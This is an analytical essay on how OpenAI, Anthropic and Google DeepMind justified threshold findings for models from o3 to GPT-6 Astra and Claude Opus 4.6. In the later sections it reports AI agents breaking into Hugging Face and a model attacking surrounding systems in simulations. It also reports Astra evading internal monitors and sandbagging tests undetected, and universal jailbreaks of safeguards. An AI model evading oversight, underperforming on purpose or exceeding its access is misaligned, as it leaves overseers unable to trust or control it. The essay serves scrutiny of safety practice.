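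OpenAI's summary of the biology results gives one explicit reason for its decision. OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that this risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal. This reasoning is sensible for experts, but the High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI wrote only two things about novices, that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It took this statement from the system card for deep research, an earlier product, and did not say whether o3 was any closer to the threshold.

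OpenAI justified its cybersecurity decision better in the same card, by connecting the test results to the threshold in a way the biology section does not. It found o3 below High in cybersecurity because the model did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges and could not break into either of two simulated networks unless testers gave it code for the solution. A reader can dispute the first reason and ask what success rate would be enough, since o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges. The second reason is easy to follow, because the threshold describes end-to-end attacks and o3 could not carry one out unaided.

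OpenAI also did not publish the scores that would have changed its decision. Under its framework, the advisory group may find a model below High if its results stay under preset indicative thresholds. The system card does not give these thresholds for biology or say that o3 stayed under them.

A few sentences of reasoning would have been enough. OpenAI might have argued, for example, that a novice cannot tell good laboratory advice from bad, so an adviser who gets about half of all troubleshooting questions wrong would lead most novices astray. It might have added that a ProtocolQA score above the experts' consensus would have changed its finding. This argument may be wrong, because the median PhD scientist got more than half of the same questions wrong, and most people would still expect a novice to benefit from being able to consult one. But critics could have disputed the argument, and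 they could have held OpenAI to it when the next model scored higher.

OpenAI still saw a need for precautions with a model it rated below High, and had already put a monitor in place to block dangerous biology answers. Outside testers spent about a thousand hours trying to draw out such answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but 4 of them, though OpenAI noted that the simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after a refusal. These precautions help justify releasing o3, but they don't support the finding that it was below High.

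### Stein-Perlman's two complaints

Other AI companies also left this step out. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety. He made two complaints, which call for different remedies.

He complained first that the companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. On o3, he said OpenAI had not explained how test results translate into uplift or what results would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind had found that its Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. The company gave results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores, so readers could not tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert, or as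 good as an expert and still safe. Anthropic had said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its danger threshold while its larger model, Claude Opus 4, might not be, but being weaker than Opus 4 does not show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic also listed a threshold for many of its individual tests, but mostly did not explain what these thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

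Anthropic had said of an earlier model that one set of biology questions had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman also noticed that, in its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic neither repeated nor withdrew this statement, and did not explain the change.

He overstated his case against OpenAI in one respect. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on three of the tests, but it scored below the experts' consensus on two of them. His main objection still holds, because OpenAI never said that the consensus was the threshold that mattered.

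The other complaint was that the companies had drawn too little ability out of their models. Testers call this work elicitation. It includes giving a model suitable tools, prompting it well, and letting it try more than once. Stein-Perlman gave several examples:

- METR had scored an older Claude model at 0.51 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's own test of the same model gave 0.21, and its test of the successor gave 0.24.
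- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to credit the model with several attempts, and got about 0.72.
- Meta's testers reported 5% on one set of cybersecurity tests. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation and got 100%.

These gaps are large, but none of the examples concerns biology, and Stein-Perlman called them cherry-picked. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The examples show that a careless test can badly understate a model's abilities, but not that OpenAI's biology tests did so. OpenAI said it had tried special training, prompting and added tools on o3, and that its results were still only a lower bound. It did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge how hard it had tried.

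A company can fix the first problem by writing a page of argument, which Stein-Perlman said "should be easy". Better elicitation takes staff time and computing power, and outsiders can verify it only if they have access to the model.

None of the three companies appears to have published a point-by-point reply. In the discussion under the post, one reader defended Anthropic, arguing that its high thresholds were reasonable if current tests are nearly worthless as measures of real ability. The argument has some merit, since a written test may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. But nearly worthless tests cannot support a finding of "not crossed" either, so a company that distrusts its tests needs other evidence for that conclusion.

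### From a test score to a novice at the bench

The best public evidence on how written tests relate to laboratory work came in February 2026, when Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Some had AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

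So access to models that rivaled experts on written tests did not raise the completion rate. Most of the novices still failed to get from correct answers to a finished experiment. This counts against the first argument in the earlier virology example, which inferred from a high score alone that a model would meaningfully help a novice.

The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as one that let a third of novices finish, but it does not prove that the models gave no help. With groups of roughly equal size, about 4 people finished with AI and 5 without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would have nearly doubled the success rate. Because so few people finished in either group, the completion rate is also a poor measure of smaller gains along the way.

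The trial is even weaker evidence about 2026 models. A newer model might detect a mistake in a photograph of a cell culture, or prompt the novice for a detail that an older model would have missed. Novices have also had more practice with chatbots since then. A developer that cites the trial as evidence about a new model has to argue that the obstacles from 2025 remain.

The trial suggests that OpenAI's finding on o3 may well have been right. But OpenAI made its decision ten months before the results came out, and it had not argued that written tests overstate practical help. Under the rule in *Chenery*, an agency in that position could not use the new evidence to defend its decision.

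### STREAM, a standard for reporting the tests

Stein-Perlman picked his examples. A more systematic way of comparing the reports is STREAM, a standard that eight researchers led by Tegan McCaslin published in August 2025 after consulting people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It sets out what a developer should report about question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

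- how the test relates to a threat, including which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out;
- how the authors built and graded it;
- how testers elicited the model's best performance;
- how the model performed, and how uncertain the result is;
- how people performed, or what other comparison the developer used;
- how the developer interpreted the results, including what would have led it to a different conclusion.

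Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 apply to one test. A report partially satisfies a criterion if it has every element the standard lists as the minimum. It fully satisfies the criterion if it also has all or most of the elements listed for full credit. A developer that withholds something for security reasons can still get credit if a third party vouches for the missing part.

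In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write the standard, applied it to model reports from that spring. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because their reports were among the most detailed available. Usually two of the researchers graded each test separately, and then all three settled disagreements in a meeting. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalizing them.

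For o3, OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 on the long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic satisfied at most 11 of 23 on any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19, again counting partial satisfaction. Each company reported some things that the others left out. For example, Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially satisfied in at least one of the three reports, so a company could improve considerably just by adopting its rivals' reporting practices.

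Omitting human scores can also change what a reader concludes from a model's results. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which makes its scores look like ordinary progress. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close enough on the other three that the difference might be chance. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

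OpenAI's virology result had a different weakness. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at troubleshooting. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, later tested both models on a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably missed a real improvement, and the test bears directly on the threshold. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, however, because it came out after the system card.

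No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, even from Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, and none fully described its elicitation. None stated what evidence would have led the company to a higher risk finding. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that such evidence is hard to specify in advance when a company weighs many kinds together. They suggested that the company publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, without promising to be bound by it. OpenAI already sets such levels internally and would only have had to publish them for o3.

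A STREAM score measures how much a developer discloses about a test, not whether the test is good or the conclusion is correct, so a detailed account of an irrelevant test could earn full marks. The standard also leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by experts, which are often better evidence of uplift. This omission matters because companies relied on question-and-answer tests to very different degrees. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

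### Good policies and good decisions

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

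The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. They graded the companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although its policy committed it to sharing test results. They also credited companies for having a process without checking whether it worked, so a policy could score well for defining a threshold even if that threshold was far too high.

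OpenAI's framework ranked second of the twelve overall and first on analyzing and evaluating risk. The advisory group may have followed every step of it for o3, but the public learned only that the group had reached a conclusion.

### The six questions applied to o3

1. Did OpenAI state the rule? It stated the threshold and the 2021 baseline, but left "meaningful" undefined and did not publish the indicative levels that would have given the word some content.
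2. Did it disclose the evidence? It disclosed more than most companies, including results that looked bad for its conclusion. It also gave the US and UK government institutes for AI safety early access to test the models' biological abilities, but published nothing about what they found.
3. Do its reasons connect the evidence to the finding? No. Its one explicit reason concerns experts, and the threshold concerns novices.
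4. Did it answer contrary evidence and alternatives? It admitted that the long-form test was nearly too easy to be useful and that its models were close to High. It did not explain why beating most experts on tacit knowledge was compatible with "not crossed", or why it had not chosen "may have crossed".
5. Did it explain any change of position? It listed the changes to its framework in a change log. It did not explain why "on the cusp", a judgment about an earlier product, still fitted o3.
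6. Were its reasons genuine and given at the time? It published them with the model, and nothing suggests that they were insincere. In April 2026 OpenAI added a clearly dated section on the model's written reasoning to the online card, but it left the biology finding and its explanation as they were.

The serious failure is the missing connection in the third answer. A lenient reviewer could accept that o3 was below High, given the consensus scores and how little anyone knew about uplift in early 2025, but could not say why OpenAI thought so. In a court's terms, the finding was perhaps reasonable, but OpenAI did not reasonably explain it.

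### How biology reports have changed since

The o3 card belongs to a short period in which companies still claimed that their best models were below the lower biology threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology as a precaution, but said in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Stein-Perlman (2025) reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by late August Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

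After that change, the case for releasing a top model depends mainly on its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that prevents theft of the model. Companies still varied in how well they explained these safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though short of a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI said it had deployed "filters" without saying what they were.

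Companies still have to decide whether a model has crossed the higher thresholds, and they can still publish "not crossed" without giving a reason. The reason OpenAI gave for o3 will not help them, because OpenAI discounted help to experts, which is one way for a model to reach Critical.

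## Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra: treating a threshold as crossed as a precaution

A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can say so and apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, in February 2026 with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. This approach avoids the worst fault of the o3 finding, because the company does not claim to know something it has not shown. But it can also let a company put off finding out whether its model has crossed the threshold.

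### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding against opportunistic theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 protections had to work against sophisticated attackers, though not against governments. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

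Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections. It had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, but it turned them on anyway. It ruled out a need for stronger protections.

According to Anthropic's summary of its policy, ASL-3 protections were required unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. That rule seems to cover Claude Opus 4, yet Anthropic described the protections as proactive. The distinction matters because Anthropic could lift voluntary protections at any time, but could lift required ones only after showing that the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, but it did not say what result would lead it to that conclusion.

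The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons information, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. They target long, step-by-step help with a weapon and are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic had started this work before any model required it (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025), so it had already done much of it by the time it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 required it.

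Anthropic published its test results in the model's system card, not in the announcement, and mostly did not explain which results had been decisive, as Stein-Perlman complained. One reader, quoted alongside *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The user gets the same safeguards at release either way, but the difference matters when the company tests its next model and has no firm finding to compare it with.

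OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 without definitive evidence, then did the same for the GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reported four more biology tests. Every model tested scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and above the median expert on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote only that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as it had treated the earlier models. It did not say whether the results had brought it closer to a firm answer.

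### What "cannot rule out" has to prove

A company can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold only if it has evidence that the model gives dangerous help. It can conclude that the model has not crossed only if the model fails a test that any dangerous model would pass. To conclude that it "cannot rule out" a crossing, the company only has to show that its tests no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one, which depends on the tests as much as on the model.

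Whether that is enough to act on depends on how burdensome the action is. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of filters has a burden of 1 unit, counting computing power, staff time and annoyed customers, and would avert 100 units of harm if the model were over the threshold. The filters are worth having if the chance of a crossing is above 1%. A halt to development that averts the same harm but has a burden of 60 units is worth it only if the chance is above 60%. In general, the break-even probability is the burden of the response divided by the harm it would avert.

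A company can therefore justify inexpensive filters in a paragraph, because almost any serious doubt is enough. An expensive response requires some estimate of how likely the crossing is, since a company can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" a crossing whether the probability is 2% or 90%. The company would bear most of the losses from a halt, while other people would bear most of the harm, so a company that considered only its own losses would demand too high a probability before stopping.

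Treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear makes a company less tempted to run weak tests, because it will apply the safeguards whatever the tests show. But the company also has less reason to run good tests, and if it hasn't stated what result would lift the precaution, the safeguards may stay long after people have forgotten the reason for them. Keeping them burdens legitimate users, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

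A precautionary determination also does not show that the safeguards are good enough. The case for release then depends on those safeguards, so the company needs to justify them as carefully as it would a finding of "not crossed".

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI explained its first precautionary determination in cybersecurity much better than its finding on o3. Under its framework, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required skill at finding serious vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a score that any High model should reach on that test.

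OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any one of them could rule High out. Earlier models had always failed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. Although the tests could not establish that the model had reached High, OpenAI could no longer rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards. This reasoning connects the evidence to the finding in steps a reader can check, a connection that was missing for o3.

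The weak point is that OpenAI did not give the pass marks in the text of the card. It said that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the test that OpenAI associated with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so 3 percentage points is about 3 attempts out of 102. If this test decided the matter, a difference that could easily be chance put the two models on opposite sides of the pass mark. GPT-5.3-Codex had a clearer advantage in simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

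OpenAI also published results from Irregular, an outside security company, that are not fully consistent with its decision. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test sets, which supports OpenAI's reluctance to say that the model had definitely reached High. On two other groups of challenges, it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI did not discuss this gap, which may exist because Irregular ran the two models with different software.

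Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful when he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). His wording suggests OpenAI had found that the model reached the High threshold, but OpenAI said in the system card that it had not found this.

OpenAI disclosed several weaknesses in its safeguards. In a deliberately difficult test set, its monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, and about three in four of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Outside testers found six universal jailbreaks, which reliably get around a safeguard across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because finding such methods takes effort, its monitoring could still catch the people who use them, and the company could respond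 quickly. Ten hours is not much effort for an expert team, so the argument depends heavily on the monitoring. OpenAI did give its reasons, though, and it published the evidence against them in the same document.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The complaint concerned the risk of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its operators or sabotaging research. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that the High finding in cybersecurity required OpenAI to guard against this risk, and that OpenAI appeared not to have done so.

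The disputed words are in a table in the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's requirements for a model that is High in cybersecurity included safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the neighboring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

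OpenAI said in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that the phrase about autonomy limits the requirement as well as the risk. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Because it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

In a separate table, the framework responds to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. OpenAI could argue that this duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy, because it appears under that heading. However, the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company might make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate. This suggests that a company should argue lack of autonomy within the safeguards report, rather than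 use it as a reason not to write one.

On this reading, OpenAI could perhaps have met the requirement by setting out its evidence on autonomy and having its advisory group review that evidence as part of a safeguards case. That would have been hard, because the evidence was thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity after the fact, would not have been adequate for a safeguards case.

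OpenAI also handled uncertainty in opposite ways within one document. It assumed that the model had a dangerous cybersecurity ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model did not have dangerous autonomy, even though it had no good test for it. The card also contains evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that its network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but OpenAI should explain why it did not take the same precaution as it did in cybersecurity.

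### What SB 53 requires

The dispute had legal consequences because of California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Nolan adds that the law prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties.

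The law lets a company choose most of its own safety rules and then holds the company to them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low floor. A company must publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. It could avoid that step if it were able to change a rule's effect by explaining what it had meant all along.

Nolan reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcement but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell in February whether the complaint had led to anything. The compliance question might also differ for later models, because OpenAI has since published its separate governance framework.

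### Who decides what a company's rule means

American courts can defer to an agency's interpretation of its own unclear regulations. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police officers in St. Louis claimed overtime pay, and the Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's reading of its own regulation because it was not "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". Critics objected that this rewards an agency for writing vaguely and deciding later what it meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which a Vietnam veteran sought back payment of disability benefits, the Court voted five to four not to overrule *Auer* but put strict conditions on it.

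After *Kisor*, a judge must first try to work out what the regulation means using all the ordinary tools of legal interpretation. The judge may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still "genuinely ambiguous" and the agency's reading is reasonable. That reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment. The judge may not defer to a reading devised to defend past conduct or one that unfairly surprises people who relied on the rule.

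OpenAI would meet some of these conditions. It published its reading in an official document on the day it released the model, before Nolan reported the complaint. OpenAI also has expertise on the technical question of whether a skilled hacking model is much more dangerous when it can work alone for long periods. And it has kept to its reading since. In September, OpenAI said in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously".

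The condition of genuine ambiguity is harder to meet, because the requirement contains nothing about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, without mentioning a further condition. OpenAI noticed the ambiguity just as the requirement was about to apply for the first time. That timing makes its reading look more like a defense than a considered judgment, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since people often find out that a rule is unclear only when they have to use it.

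The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI also lacks an agency's claim to deference, and courts often interpret unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it. *Kisor* would not bind a California court in a case under SB 53, so OpenAI could not count on any deference there.

### Astra: from doubt to a finding

Crossing the Critical threshold has much more serious consequences for OpenAI than crossing High, because OpenAI has promised to halt development at Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

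The question came up in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models responsible already seemed to meet the Critical definition. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, but it published no results. It said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, which implicitly answers the critics about those models, but it gave no reasons.

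OpenAI announced stricter security for Astra, monitoring of all the model's work as an agent, and a pause in any internal activity that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did not say whether these were the Critical safeguards its framework called for, or whether the duty to halt applied to a model that was only possibly Critical. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not bind OpenAI to any mitigation practice. OpenAI nevertheless took demanding measures for Astra.

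OpenAI reached a definite finding on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and attributed the change to further evidence and testing. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

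This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and OpenAI was right to answer the obvious objection to the public benchmark. But the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI wrote that its investigation as a whole had led it to conclude that Astra met the threshold. It could have argued instead that these programs are among the best defended, so a model that can break them could probably break many others. The definition also requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's summary says "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional human help would fit the summary but not the definition, and OpenAI did not say how much help Astra had.

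### The Safety Advisory Group and the release

Neither the August nor the September post identifies who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on both the threshold and the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

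For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that the group had found the safeguards sufficient. For Astra, it wrote only "we believe" and "we now believe", without saying what the group had found. This omission matters more at Critical, where the company had far more to lose from a delay. The two posts could have read the same even if the group had recommended waiting longer and the chief executive had overruled it.

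OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical finding. It released Astra on September 3 and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

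OpenAI based its case for the release on safeguards. In one test set, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. On September 9 OpenAI added a note to the system card clarifying how this test relates to Astra's training and cautioning that the lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. The caution is sensible, but readers would have benefited from it before the release.

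OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) contained the most important evidence against the release. It reported that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it could underperform on tests without being detected. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards for both internal use and the public release. OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. This is a reasonable reply about accidental misbehavior, but it relies heavily on the model's alignment, and monitoring is supposed to help when alignment fails.

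### The six questions applied to Astra

OpenAI made two determinations about Astra, and its reasons improved between them.

| Question | August 7: cannot rule out Critical | September 1: meets Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule stated? | Yes, with the full definition | Yes, though OpenAI's summary loosened the condition about human involvement |
| Was the evidence disclosed? | No results | Main results in outline; a system card followed two days later |
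| Do reasons connect evidence to finding? | Barely: performance was strong enough to leave doubt | Partly: OpenAI did not explain the step from a few systems to "many" |
| Were contrary evidence and alternatives answered? | OpenAI repeated that earlier models were High, without reasons | OpenAI dealt with the suspect benchmark, but still gave the July critics no reasons |
| Was the change of position explained? | OpenAI cited new tests | OpenAI cited further tests, but not which result had removed its doubt |
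| Were the reasons genuine and given at the time? | Nothing suggests otherwise; published a day after the conclusion | Nothing suggests otherwise; published before the release |

A lenient reviewer would accept the September finding. The missing step is small, since few people would expect a model that can break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system to fail against most other software. Withholding technical detail that would help attackers is also easy to defend. The August announcement gave little justification, but OpenAI made it within a day and took precautions immediately. Demanding full reasons that quickly might only have delayed the warning.

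A more serious problem is that OpenAI did not show that its earlier models were below Critical. It showed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model could be weaker than Astra and still be at Critical. Stein-Perlman had made the same objection to Anthropic's finding on Claude Sonnet 4. To answer it, OpenAI needed to say which part of the definition its earlier models failed to meet, and how it knew.

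## Claude Opus 4.6: a threshold ruled out by a staff survey

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's tests could no longer support that finding, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. METR later reviewed the reasoning with access to some unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's published evidence did not establish this.

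### What crossing would have required

Since March 2025 Anthropic had used two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It crosses the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 called even the lower threshold very high. To cross it, a model must work reliably on a junior researcher's long tasks, not just do most of the short ones.

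A model that crosses AI R&D-4 must have ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic must also write an affirmative case that identifies the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report to this standard for every later, more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to rely on a difficult judgment about the threshold. It published the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 on February 10. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version and said it would show them to some external reviewers.

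When it published the report, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, whereas it had left the question open for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. Anthropic had done for Opus 4.6 roughly what a crossing would have required, so the finding made little difference to the model's safeguards. It had more effect on what Anthropic said about risk later that month.

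One internal team assessed the model's research abilities, and another criticized the first team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic designed its research tests so that a low score would rule the threshold out, while a high score would only call for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored high on most of them. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work) and 190 times faster with the standard one. In another task, it made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's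 reference solution. It scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects. Anthropic would have been confident in ruling the threshold out if the score had been below 0.6. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604.

The model still did not match the expert on the hardest version of a forecasting problem. It also failed at writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, a task Anthropic rated at about 40 hours of human work. Its compiler passed 66% of the complex tests, and the threshold was 90%. Anthropic nevertheless called the tests saturated, or close to it, and said it would stop using them. This was more careful than arguing that a model which fails a week's work cannot replace a researcher, since one or two failures among many passes are weak evidence about whether a model can do a whole job. But it left Anthropic without a measured result to base its finding on.

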